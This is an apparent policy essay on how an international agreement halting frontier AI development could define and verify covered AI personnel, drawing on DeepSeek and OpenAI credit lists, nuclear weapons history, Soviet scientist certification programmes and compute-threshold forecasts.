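Of the 49 authors with a US affiliation in the 2025 study, 31 had spent only one year in the country. The American employers and universities in their records include Google and Intel, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Judging by these records, DeepSeek did not build its team by hiring from the leading American laboratories. The core group, the 31 people credited on all five papers, was more international than the rest. Zegart and Johnston had career histories for 28 of them, and half of those 28 had spent time at institutions outside China, including eight who had been in the United States.

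OpenAlex builds its records from publications, so a year at a company may leave no trace if the person published nothing. The affiliations also include Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, an American charity for infants, which suggests that OpenAlex has merged some authors with namesakes. Such mistakes would tend to make the staff seem to have worked at more institutions than they did.

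Zegart and Johnston reject the popular view that DeepSeek relied on novices. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, and the median member of the core group had 501, compared with 338 for the authors listed on the document OpenAI released with o1. But citations measure academic standing, and someone can have hundreds without ever having trained a large model.

DeepSeek's own papers are a better guide to where the experience came from. In January 2024 its largest model had 67 billion parameters. A model with 236 billion followed in May, and V3, with 671 billion, in December, although these two use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The people credited on all the papers therefore had a year of practice at increasing scale. The company reported that V3's training had no irrecoverable jumps in the error rate and never had to return to an earlier saved version. This history is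 consistent with training know-how coming from practice, and it shows that a company can get that practice without recruiting people who already have it.

### Recruiting experts or training them

Bomb programmes also managed without recruiting from their predecessors. Nobody from the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet effort. China's designers had no help from anyone with hands-on experience of a successful programme, and China tested a bomb after about nine years. According to MacKenzie, every programme outside the United States that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded on its first test. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where more recent programmes found their workers if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make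 it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

A state that was not in a hurry could train its own AI experts, but it is hard to say how long that would take. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and released V3 at the end of 2024, but it could hire openly and learn from a field that was still publishing. A covert project would have to recruit quietly and give its staff practice on a hidden cluster, and after a few years of restrictions it would find fewer new results to copy. But AI systems might supply some of the expertise that its recruits lacked.

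How much a project needs people with scarce know-how also depends on its goal. Papers, code and downloadable models from before the agreement would still exist, so a group that only wanted to reproduce a model of that period would need chips more than rare expertise. Similarly, in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb reasonably quickly. A project that aimed well beyond the old frontier would have no recipe to follow, so it would depend much more on people who can judge which untested methods are likely to work at scale. These are the people whose disappearance inspectors would most want to notice.

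A long halt would make people with frontier training experience rarer. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped for perhaps two generations, and no new designers learned from the old ones, anyone who resumed it would have to reinvent much of it. AI skills might go out of date sooner because methods change quickly, but for some years the number of people with frontier experience would fall and inspectors would learn more from each remaining name.

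### Knowledge that belongs to a team

A single student of Lawrence's could bring enough know-how to a new laboratory to build a cyclotron there. More than twenty British scientists came home from Los Alamos, where they had worked in many parts of the laboratory, but even together they did not know everything needed to build the bomb. They could list its components and knew some useful tricks for handling plutonium, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had once thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems, but the laboratory ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000.

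Weapons designers' judgement was also partly collective. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues, and no design went into production without intensive review. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But few of them had designed a weapon, and bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard for them to work alongside Los Alamos designers. Livermore's first three tests were disappointing, and it had no success until March 1955. MacKenzie attributes part of the failure to Livermore's deliberate choice of unfamiliar designs, so we can't tell how much was due to the lack of experienced colleagues.

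Frontier training know-how appears to be spread across many people, more like that for the atomic bomb than for the cyclotron. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3, and about thirty more with data annotation. The R1 paper lists 18 of its 194 contributors as core, but even those 18 presumably relied on others to prepare data and keep the cluster running. An engineer who joined a covert project would bring a valuable part of the know-how, but would still have to train colleagues or find people who had the rest.

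A list of names and employers doesn't capture this kind of knowledge, but a list can also record who has worked with whom. If each entry gives a person's past projects, teams and dates, inspectors can look for related departures. Suppose a pretraining lead, two infrastructure engineers and a data specialist leave three different companies in the same spring. Their names and employers wouldn't connect them, but their work histories might show that they had all worked on the same run two years earlier, which would be a reason to ask where they are now. Companies would resist providing this much detail, because a competitor could use it to decide which group to hire.

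A state could leave a whole laboratory in its usual building and secretly change what it works on, and even a detailed list of personnel would not reveal the change. The team would keep its shared knowledge and nobody would go missing, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and checks of the declared work.

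## Which technical roles hold the critical knowledge

Anyone drafting a definition has to decide which specialists a covert project would need most if it could recruit only a few experienced people. Some specialists prevent failures that would ruin a large training run, while others make the run cheaper or the finished model easier to sell. Nobody appears to have measured how long a capable outsider, such as a good software engineer who has never worked on a frontier model, would take to learn each job. So any estimate has to rest on how much of the work developers have published and how often a learner gets the chance to practise.

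### Pretraining and scaling research

Pretraining researchers choose a model's design, its size, the amount of text it learns from, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Trying every option at full size would take too much compute, so they train many small models and extrapolate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this. Meta fitted formulas to runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, then applied them to a planned run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the largest experiment. The formulas gave a size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens of text, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

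Choosing the wrong model size wastes computation, but Meta found that small errors did little harm, and less as the amount of computation grew. It is harder to tell which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. When Meta ended training with practice questions for a school mathematics test, the score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24 per cent, but that of its 405-billion-parameter model barely changed.

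New model designs bring new kinds of failure. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) describes a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If the same experts keep getting the tokens, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual solution is a penalty for uneven use, which harms the model if it is too strong. DeepSeek's researchers instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus and lowered it whenever that expert received too many tokens.

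Meta reports that Llama 3's final training run was stable, and DeepSeek reports the same for V3. These reports may make pretraining look easier than it is, because developers seldom publish reports on failed runs, and DeepSeek's published costs leave out earlier experiments. An outsider could probably reproduce a published design within months, but learning to judge an untested one might take a year or two, including at least one large run, because only large runs show whether a judgement was right.

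A covert project would need such a person only if it aimed well beyond the old frontier. These researchers are also hard to monitor through the chips they use. None of Meta's scaling experiments exceeded 10²² FLOP, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not require monitoring any of them as training runs. The draft would still restrict much of this work as research, but inspectors would need to know who was doing it.

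### Training infrastructure and chip-level software

In a large run, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,000 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because automated tools handled the rest.

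If a team without such tools needed two hours to recover from each failure, it would lose roughly 40 per cent of its time. The engineers who can build the tools are therefore harder to replace than the people who monitor the training run. But a project that obtained a developer's tools and training code would need fewer people in both roles.

Faults that don't stop the run can be worse. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally, so Meta's engineers wrote software to identify the chips most likely to be responsible. They also found several numerical errors by splitting the same model among chips in different ways and comparing the results. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, a set of unsigned notes on a talk, similarly describes engineers investigating many apparently unrelated faults, and links them to a bug in a basic function for adding numbers.

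Other engineers write the software that controls individual chips and the traffic between them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that chips could exchange data and calculate at the same time. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves time and memory but makes rounding errors larger. In tests on two smaller models, their method kept the training error within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result. When they tried a simpler way of rounding one set of values, a model with 16 billion parameters failed to train properly over about 300 billion tokens. An inexperienced engineer who makes this kind of mistake may waste a lot of computation before noticing it.

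A programmer from scientific computing or a large cloud company might be useful within a few months, and able to keep a training run going on thousands of chips after about a year. A covert project needs such people less if its cluster is small. DeepSeek's cluster had about an eighth as many chips as Meta's. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of that size would stop about once a day, which a small team could handle without sophisticated tools. A project with few chips would benefit more from chip-level programmers, because it could not make up for slow software by adding hardware. However, it could do without them by using published libraries and accepting a longer run.

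These cases date from 2024. Later developers could read how Meta and DeepSeek solved their problems, but they also had to learn to run reinforcement learning on large clusters, which raises problems of its own.

### Data

Meta's data staff removed duplicate documents and sorted text by language and quality. They trained small models on different mixtures of sources to predict which mixture would suit a large one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the final mixture was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in many languages. The team kept adjusting the mixture during training, adding recent web pages and cutting back sources they had come to think were poor. To test whether a small specialised collection was worth including, they took a half-trained model and finished its training with that collection as 30 per cent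 of the text.

A training run usually finishes even when its data is bad, but the model turns out worse than it could have been, or looks better than it is because its training text included test questions. Meta credits most of Llama 3's improvement over its predecessors to better data and larger scale, and says the design hardly changed. A definition that covered network designers but not senior data researchers would therefore miss people who had more effect on the result.

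An engineer who has worked on a search engine could probably build the filters for training data in a few months. Choosing the mixture of data takes longer to learn, since each test requires another training run. A covert project could avoid much of this work by using datasets assembled before the agreement or a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, used a model in its R1 series to generate some of V3's reasoning examples. The project would still need people to choose among such sources, but perhaps only one or two. The annotators who write and mark examples are much easier to replace, whether they work for the developer or an outside supplier.

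### Post-training and reinforcement learning

The role of post-training researchers has changed more since 2024 than any other. For Llama 3, Meta asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained the model on their preferences in six rounds. Meta also tried reinforcement learning on answers the model had just generated, but found that a simpler method took less compute and worked better. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2,788,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2 per cent.

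Reinforcement learning soon took a larger share of training computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining computation, and that reinforcement learning computation grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

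Specialists in reinforcement learning create tasks that software can grade, decide how the grades should change the model's parameters, and keep training stable over thousands of updates. A model's answers may grow so long that training slows down or becomes unstable, or the model may stop trying varied approaches. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better in short runs do worse in long ones, and that some choices become unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours. Someone who had only run small experiments would not have seen these problems.

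One subtle fault comes from running two copies of the model. One copy attempts the tasks, using software built for speed, while the other learns from the attempts. Rounding differences lead the copies to give slightly different probabilities to the same words. The training method weights each attempt by dividing one probability by the other, so these differences distort the updates. MiniMax found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduces the problem. When Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix, the estimated ceiling on their model's performance rose from 52 to 61 per cent of test problems solved.

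The fix did not settle the matter, and three papers on it followed in 2026: *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* in May, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* in September, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* in October. But all this research is public, so an outsider can learn from it without joining a frontier company.

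Khatri and colleagues call the method for scaling up reinforcement learning "more art than science", which supports covering the people who practise it. But they also did a good deal to make it less of an art. After more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, they found that performance follows a predictable curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score and R(C) the score after computation C. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A team can fit the curve to the early part of a run and abandon a method whose ceiling is too low. When the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. Their recipe combines methods that others had already published.

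With that recipe, an outsider who already knows machine learning might run a competent project after about six months. But the experiments used mathematics and some programming problems, whose answers software can check. Tasks that take hours and have no clear answer probably still require experience. A covert team that only wanted to catch up could rely on distillation instead.

### Inference

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. Inference engineers make this fast and cheap, so a company needs far fewer chips to serve the same customers. A covert project has no customers, so programmers who maintain serving software seem like obvious people to leave off the list.

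Reinforcement learning has weakened that argument, because the model must generate enormous numbers of attempts during training. Khatri and colleagues use some of their chips to generate attempts and the rest to learn from them. The run became much more efficient when the generating chips never had to wait for the learning chips. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes a system that spans thousands of chips and sends updated parameters from the learning chips to the generating chips in under ten seconds. Anyone who builds such a system needs to understand both training and inference.

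Many companies run large models, so the skills needed to run them are more common than experience of frontier training, and a good systems programmer could learn them in months. An engineer who only keeps a chatbot running is probably not worth covering, but one who has connected inference to a large reinforcement learning run is, for the same reasons as other infrastructure staff.

### Evaluation and safety

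Evaluation staff test what a model can do, and researchers use the results to choose between methods. Without reliable tests, a project may spend months on changes that don't help. But a covert project could probably do without a separate evaluation team, because researchers can run many tests themselves. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and measured their model on them every 100 updates. Learning to use published tests takes weeks, although designing a good new one may need expert knowledge of the subject.

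Safety work includes very different jobs. Some staff train models to refuse dangerous requests or behave honestly, using the same methods as other post-training researchers. Others probe models for weaknesses, write policy, or build software to detect misuse. A covert project might do without most of the second group, since it has no public users to protect. But it would still want a model that follows instructions reliably, so it could benefit from the first group's skills.

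### Counting roles in three credit lists

A verification body would have to match these descriptions to named people, which can be hard to do from developers' published credits. DeepSeek's credits for V3 list 150 people under research and engineering, 31 under data annotation, and 18 under business and compliance. Two of the 150 also appear in another group, and asterisks mark ten who had left the company. DeepSeek does not say which of the 150 worked on pretraining.

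OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) is far more specific. It sorts the people who worked on adding image understanding to GPT-4 into about two dozen groups. No group is called "pretraining", and only one person has the word in their job title, so a definition that depended on that label would cover only that person. A more sensible definition would include the groups for architecture, data, distributed training infrastructure, cluster scaling, hardware correctness and "training run babysitting", which means watching a run for trouble.

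OpenAI's credits for o1 have no pretraining group either. They list 168 people under reasoning research and about 70 under safety, with some overlap. The table compares three possible definitions of frontier AI personnel. The narrowest covers only pretraining. "All model training" adds post-training and alignment data, and "all technical staff" also includes evaluation, safety research, attack testing, deployment engineering and security. The counts for GPT-4V leave out policy, legal, design, product and communications staff.

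| Definition | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4V | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Unknown, at most 150 | 35 | Nobody identifiable |
| All model training | At most 150, or 180 with annotators | 48 | Up to 168 |
| All technical staff | 150, or 180 with annotators | 91 | About 220 |

For GPT-4V, widening the definition from pretraining staff to everyone who worked on model training adds only 13 people, because six of the 19 credited with post-training or alignment data also worked in the pretraining groups. Including all technical staff adds another 43. Of these, 24 are credited with deployment engineering, including work on the ChatGPT website and app, and six are included only because they helped with evaluation data. One of those six is also credited with legal work, so a list of "technical staff" based on these headings would apparently include a lawyer.

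Job labels also don't show how much people move between kinds of work. OpenAI credits one engineer with work on architecture, data, training infrastructure, post-training, safety research and inference. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credits two colleagues with an early effort to scale up reinforcement learning, with much of the company's infrastructure and with leading GPT-4's pretraining. An official who asked only for each person's main role would record only part of what these people know.

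Credits also do not show how much work each person did, so a specialist who spent a year on a training run and a colleague who helped for two weeks may have identical entries. When Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what developers spend on staff, they had to assume for most models that a typical contributor gave about a fifth of a full-time job, with anything from 5 to 80 per cent plausible.

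If a host state could choose how to describe its staff, it could follow DeepSeek's example and report one large group. Inspectors would then have the names but no way to tell whom to interview. The agreement would therefore need to define its own roles and let each person hold several.

### Is a pretraining-only definition out of date?

Limiting the definition to people who work on pretraining is convenient because pretraining has traditionally used most of the computation, few organisations do it at scale, and the resulting list is short. But the growth of reinforcement learning gives drafters good reason to reconsider. OpenAI's credits for o1, a major advance, name 168 people for the research behind it without placing any of them under pretraining, so a definition based on pretraining alone could miss them.

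A covert project could also skip pretraining. DeepSeek has published V3's parameters, so anyone who kept a copy could start from it. On 512 chips of the type DeepSeek used, V3's pretraining would take about seven months, but the reinforcement learning reported for R1-Zero would take about eight days if the chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's. Such a project would need specialists in reinforcement learning and people who could run a large model, but perhaps nobody who had pretrained one. In that case, a list restricted to pretraining staff would include none of the project's members, so nobody checking it would notice that they had gone missing.

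Supporters of the narrower definition can reply that reinforcement learning can improve an old model only up to a limit. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger starting model reached a considerably higher ceiling, which suggests that a project aiming far beyond the old frontier would eventually have to pretrain a new model. They also published a recipe that makes expertise in reinforcement learning less scarce. And many specialists in reinforcement learning would be on the list anyway. Judging by matching names, ten of the 35 people in GPT-4V's pretraining groups later worked on o1's reasoning research.

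The overlap offers limited reassurance because it leaves 158 of the 168 people on o1 unaccounted for. Some of them had no doubt worked on other pretraining runs, but the state would have to find out who. A project working from old models could also do harm before it ran into their limits, and it is unclear how long that would take.

Developers also disagree about where pretraining ends. Meta counts the training that taught Llama 3 to handle long documents as part of pretraining, whereas DeepSeek reports the corresponding work on V3 as a separate stage. An agreement that covered only pretraining staff could therefore include an engineer at one company and exclude an engineer doing almost the same job at the other.

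On balance, a definition limited to pretraining is out of date. A better test would cover people who design or run large-scale pretraining or post-training, along with the engineers who make it possible. Covering everyone who does post-training would go too far, because it would include staff at every small company that adapts a downloaded model to answer customers' questions. For reinforcement learning, the agreement would have to count the computation used to generate attempts at tasks as well as the computation used to learn from them. Otherwise, developers could report a very large training run as mostly inference.

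### Should safety and evaluation staff be covered?

One argument for covering safety staff is that someone who can train a model to refuse dangerous requests can often train it to do other things. OpenAI credits roughly 70 people with safety work on o1, and 15 of them, including four of the eight safety leads, are also listed under reasoning research. Evaluators would also make good witnesses, because they would be among the first to know if a model could do more than its developer had declared. And if the agreement exempted safety teams, a company could keep a researcher off the list by changing her job title.

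The main objection is that such a rule would burden the research an agreement is meant to allow time for. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to control superintelligence. That requires more people to go into safety research, and some would hesitate if it meant years of interviews and reports on where they work. A safety researcher who expected to be treated as a possible violator might also be less willing to tell inspectors about a problem.

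The o1 credits suggest a way through, because the overlap is concentrated in a few groups:

| Safety group for o1 | People credited | Also in reasoning research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leads | 8 | 4 |
| Safety research | 14 | 4 |
| Safety infrastructure | 17 | 0 |
| Evaluation of dangerous abilities | 17 | 3 |
| Internal attack testing | 4 | 3 |
| External attack testing | 3 | 0 |
| Safety leadership | 7 | 1 |

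Almost a third of the researchers and half of the leads have a credit for reasoning research, but none of the 17 infrastructure engineers has one. Covering the whole safety department would add more than 50 people, most of whom would be of little use to a covert project. The counts miss some relevant experience, because at least two of the safety researchers without a reasoning credit on o1 had worked on alignment data or post-training for GPT-4V the year before.

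The same rule could therefore apply to safety staff as to everyone else. Those who design or run large-scale training would be covered because of that work, whatever their department is called. Project-based coverage would be enough for evaluators and attack testers, since inspectors would mainly want to interview them about the models they had tested. Some cases would still be borderline. For example, a researcher might develop a better way to train honest models and find that it also makes them more capable. She would be covered if she tested the method in a large run, but if she used only small models, inspectors would have to decide whether the method itself was restricted research.

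## Experience thresholds and how to measure them

A definition by role does not distinguish an engineer who ran a training job on eight chips for a weekend from one who ran a job on ten thousand for three months, and both can put "distributed training" on their CVs. A drafter would therefore probably add an experience threshold, a test of past work that decides who goes on the list. The obvious test is whether someone has led a frontier-scale run, but officials could disagree about how large the run must have been, what counts as leading it, whether it had to succeed, and how recent it must be.

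### Four clauses and their records

Published proposals don't go into these questions, so the clauses in this table are only one way of answering them.

| Part of the test | Possible wording | Best record |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The run used at least the threshold amount of computation, counting every stage of the model's training and any answers it generated for that training | Logs of chip-hours, checked against the size of the model and its data |
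| Responsibility | For at least 30 days in total, the person made or approved changes that affected the whole run, alone or with others | Code history and cluster permissions |
| Success | A run counts once it has used the threshold amount, even if the developer abandoned it or discarded the model | Cluster logs and saved copies of the model |
| Recency | The person did this work less than five years before the agreement took effect, or at any time since | Dates in payroll and project files |

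Scale is the easiest part to check, because inspectors can estimate it in two ways. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic steps per parameter for every token of text, so

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta calculated from its scaling formulas that Llama 3 should have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta had planned. Inspectors can make a second estimate of the compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If the two estimates differ several-fold, inspectors can ask why.

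Responsibility is much harder to prove. Job titles are nearly useless because some AI companies call almost all their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". Credit lists are public and hard to withdraw, but they exist only for models that a developer has announced, and they often list the people who made the decisions together with everyone else.

Cluster permission logs show who could start, stop or change a job. Companies keep these logs for security, so nobody wrote the older ones with a treaty in mind. But an administrator may have rights over every job on a cluster without having chosen a learning rate. Code history is better evidence of who made the choices, because developers keep their training code and settings in systems that record who wrote each change, who approved it and when. Someone who spent three months changing the data mixture and the learning rate was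 helping to lead the run, whatever their title. Code history misses decisions made in meetings, and a company could rewrite it, although it would have to alter the backups and other copies to match.

An employer's certificate is a signed statement of what someone did on a run. It can cover unannounced models and explain gaps in the other records. It is also the easiest record for a dishonest state to falsify, and the United States has found that certificates can be poor evidence.

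### Certifying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its underpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do peaceful research. A sister centre in Ukraine followed. The Moscow centre's founding agreement, as quoted by National Academies Press, gives priority to people with "knowledge and skills related to weapons of mass destruction or missile delivery systems", so somebody had to decide who had such knowledge and skills.

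The US State Department looked for projects in which senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the scientists' own governments certified who qualified, and the Department could not check this independently. Between 1994 and 2000 it funded about 9,700 senior scientists, which was between an eighth and a third of the original number, based on estimates ranging from 30,000 to 75,000. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry submitted no proposals, so the Department had no access to their scientists. A state could similarly keep its best AI researchers off a list by never certifying them.

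The US Department of Energy ran a similar scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, with a more explicit test. It distinguished people who had researched, designed, made or tested weapons of mass destruction (direct experience) from those who had worked only on the underlying technologies (indirect experience) and those with no relevant experience. At least 60 per cent of the staff on each project were supposed to have direct or indirect experience from before 1991. To be paid, participants also had to declare their expertise, which their institute's director and then the responsible ministry certified.

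GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) compared this test with the records of 97 projects, which had 6,453 participants:

- 3,472 participants, or 54 per cent, had not claimed any weapons experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid.
- 58 of the 97 projects missed the 60 per cent requirement.
- 972 participants had birth dates in 1970 or later, which made them unlikely to have contributed to Soviet weapons programmes.

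The auditors had picked 207 of the scheme's 929 projects by judgement, and only 97 of those had usable payment records, so the percentages may not hold for the whole scheme. The Department of Energy replied that its records for all projects showed a majority with weapons experience, but GAO could not confirm this. The figures also depend on what people claimed, and some may not have disclosed past weapons work. Laboratory officials said that staff on one project had been told not to discuss their weapons work, although payment records suggested that they had been free to declare it.

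The failures to check participants' backgrounds are more informative than the percentages. Projects went through eight to ten stages of review, yet GAO found no written analysis of participants' weapons backgrounds in any of the project files it examined. The Russian government refused to provide CVs for projects paid through the Moscow centre. Staff at five American laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to check people's credentials. One project proposed 27 participants and eventually paid 152, and its files showed no sign that anyone had reviewed the additional people. In another case, a laboratory official was confident that an institute employed former biological weapons scientists, but its project leader told the auditors that neither he nor the institute had ever done such work. An AI agreement that relied on certificates would need some interviews to test them.

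The categories were inconsistent. The Moscow centre had nine codes for nuclear expertise, ranging from detonators to submarine reactors, while the Ukrainian centre had one. Neither centre's codes recorded how senior someone had been or when they had done the work. Dates of birth were a useful check because they did not depend on anyone's opinion of a scientist's expertise. For AI, inspectors could compare the date a company hired someone with the dates of the run that person supposedly led.

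Certificates are even less reliable for AI, because few people would volunteer evidence that put them on a list of possible treaty violators. A scheme can leave applicants to prove their own expertise when they want to qualify. The science centres, for example, paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4, so people had a reason to claim weapons experience. A special US visa scheme for Soviet scientists also gave people a reason to claim expertise. Federal Register (1995) describes up to 750 visas for people with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or current work on related defence projects. The Department of Homeland Security (2005) later adopted a new limit of 950 and changed the evidence that applicants had to submit.

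### Choosing a compute figure

Experience in AI can be measured by the size of the training runs a person has worked on, which doesn't depend on an institute director's opinion of that person. The Soviet programmes had no such measure. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP for training runs and bans those above 10²⁴, with a stricter limit of 10²³ for post-training. These figures could serve as experience thresholds, but they were set for training runs and may not suit a test of experience.

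A threshold of 10²² operations would cover people with quite ordinary experience, since a university group could complete a run of that size. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them can finish the run in about 18 days. The draft would allow a cluster that small to operate outside monitored facilities.

A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to defend, because everyone on the list would have led a run that the agreement now prohibits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁴ would include the people who led these runs, while 10²⁵ would miss them.

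The choice of compute threshold also greatly affects the length of the list. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, two of them above 10²⁶. The following month, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that were probably above 10²³. The number above 10²⁴ must have been between those two counts, so if ten people led each run, a threshold of 10²⁴ would have produced between about 300 and 3,000 entries, before removing repeats.

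Both sources also forecast how the numbers would grow. The table again assumes ten leaders per run and counts people more than once if they led several runs.

| Runs counted | Forecast number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 10 | About 100 |
| Above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | About 30 | About 300 |
| Above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 81 (45 to 148) | 810 (450 to 1,480) |
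| Above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 (103 to 306) | 1,650 (1,030 to 3,060) |
| Above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030 (Epoch AI) | Over 200 | Over 2,000 |

Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are less independent than they look. Kumar and Manning project the total computation available for AI and divide it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run and assumes that the sizes of other runs will be distributed below it much as they were in the past. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models to 528, depending mainly on investment and on how many developers stay near the frontier. The numbers are about a year and a half old, but no newer forecast of this kind appears to have been published.

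Both forecasts also leave out some runs that matter for a list of people. Neither includes models that a developer never revealed, which would include most failed runs. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model because R1 began as a copy of V3, so people who led only R1's post-training would be additional entries on the list.

Removing repeats would shorten the list, perhaps considerably. The number of names is

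names = runs × leaders per run × share leading for the first time

If there were 200 runs with ten leaders each, and 40 per cent of those leaders were newcomers, the list would have 800 names. Nobody seems to have measured the share of newcomers, and ten leaders per run is a guess. DeepSeek credits 18 core contributors on R1, and with 18 leaders per run the list would have 1,440 names.

Both forecasts assume that development continues. An agreement would stop new runs above its limit, so the number of people with the relevant experience would stop growing, except for any who gained it illegally. By Epoch AI's figures, a list based on 10²⁶ would have about 300 entries if the agreement took effect at the start of 2027, and more than 2,000 at the start of 2030.

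### Letting the figure move

A threshold could instead rise with the frontier, covering only runs within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. The list of people would still grow, because they would stay on it after the threshold had risen past their run. Over four years, about 60 runs would produce about 600 entries, compared with 810 entries under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. The gap would widen later, because the number of runs above any fixed figure grows faster each year.

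The rising threshold depends on the size of the largest run, which a developer may keep secret, so people could not be sure whether they were covered. It also misses teams that build capable models with less compute. The largest run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have narrowly excluded the leaders of DeepSeek-R1.

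After a halt, the threshold ought to move down instead, because better algorithms would let smaller runs reach the same capability. At the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues estimate, the computation needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

where C₀ is the computation needed at the start. A capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years and less than 10²⁴ after five. Restrictions on research should slow this decline, but probably wouldn't stop it.

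Scher and colleagues would allow negotiators to change the limits on training after the agreement takes effect. But lowering the experience threshold for past runs would be a mistake. Someone who led a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025 learned to train a fairly weak model with the methods of 2025, and later improvements in algorithms do not add to what she knows. This reasoning does not apply to new runs. A team that legally trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP five years into an agreement might match a model that once took over 10²⁶ FLOP, and its leaders would have learned how to do it.

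A workable rule would keep a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁴, for runs before the agreement and apply a falling threshold to runs after it. If the falling threshold started at 10²⁴ and were divided by three each year, it would approach 10²² after four years. By then it would cover the leaders of almost every monitored run, and inspectors could identify them from the applications for approval.

Computation would still become a worse measure of experience over time. A covert project with efficient methods and a small cluster has less use for someone who once kept 16,000 chips working together, and more use for someone who knows the newest methods.

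### Four difficult cases

Suppose a research director is credited with a training run, but her deputy chose the settings, monitored the run and decided when to restart it. A test based on titles or public credits would probably cover only the director. The responsibility clause also covers the deputy, because his changes appear in the code history even if she approved every one. The clause is limited to changes that affected the whole run, because officials could otherwise include too many people by treating every small correction as leadership. The 30-day minimum is arbitrary and would exclude someone who fixed a failing run in two weeks.

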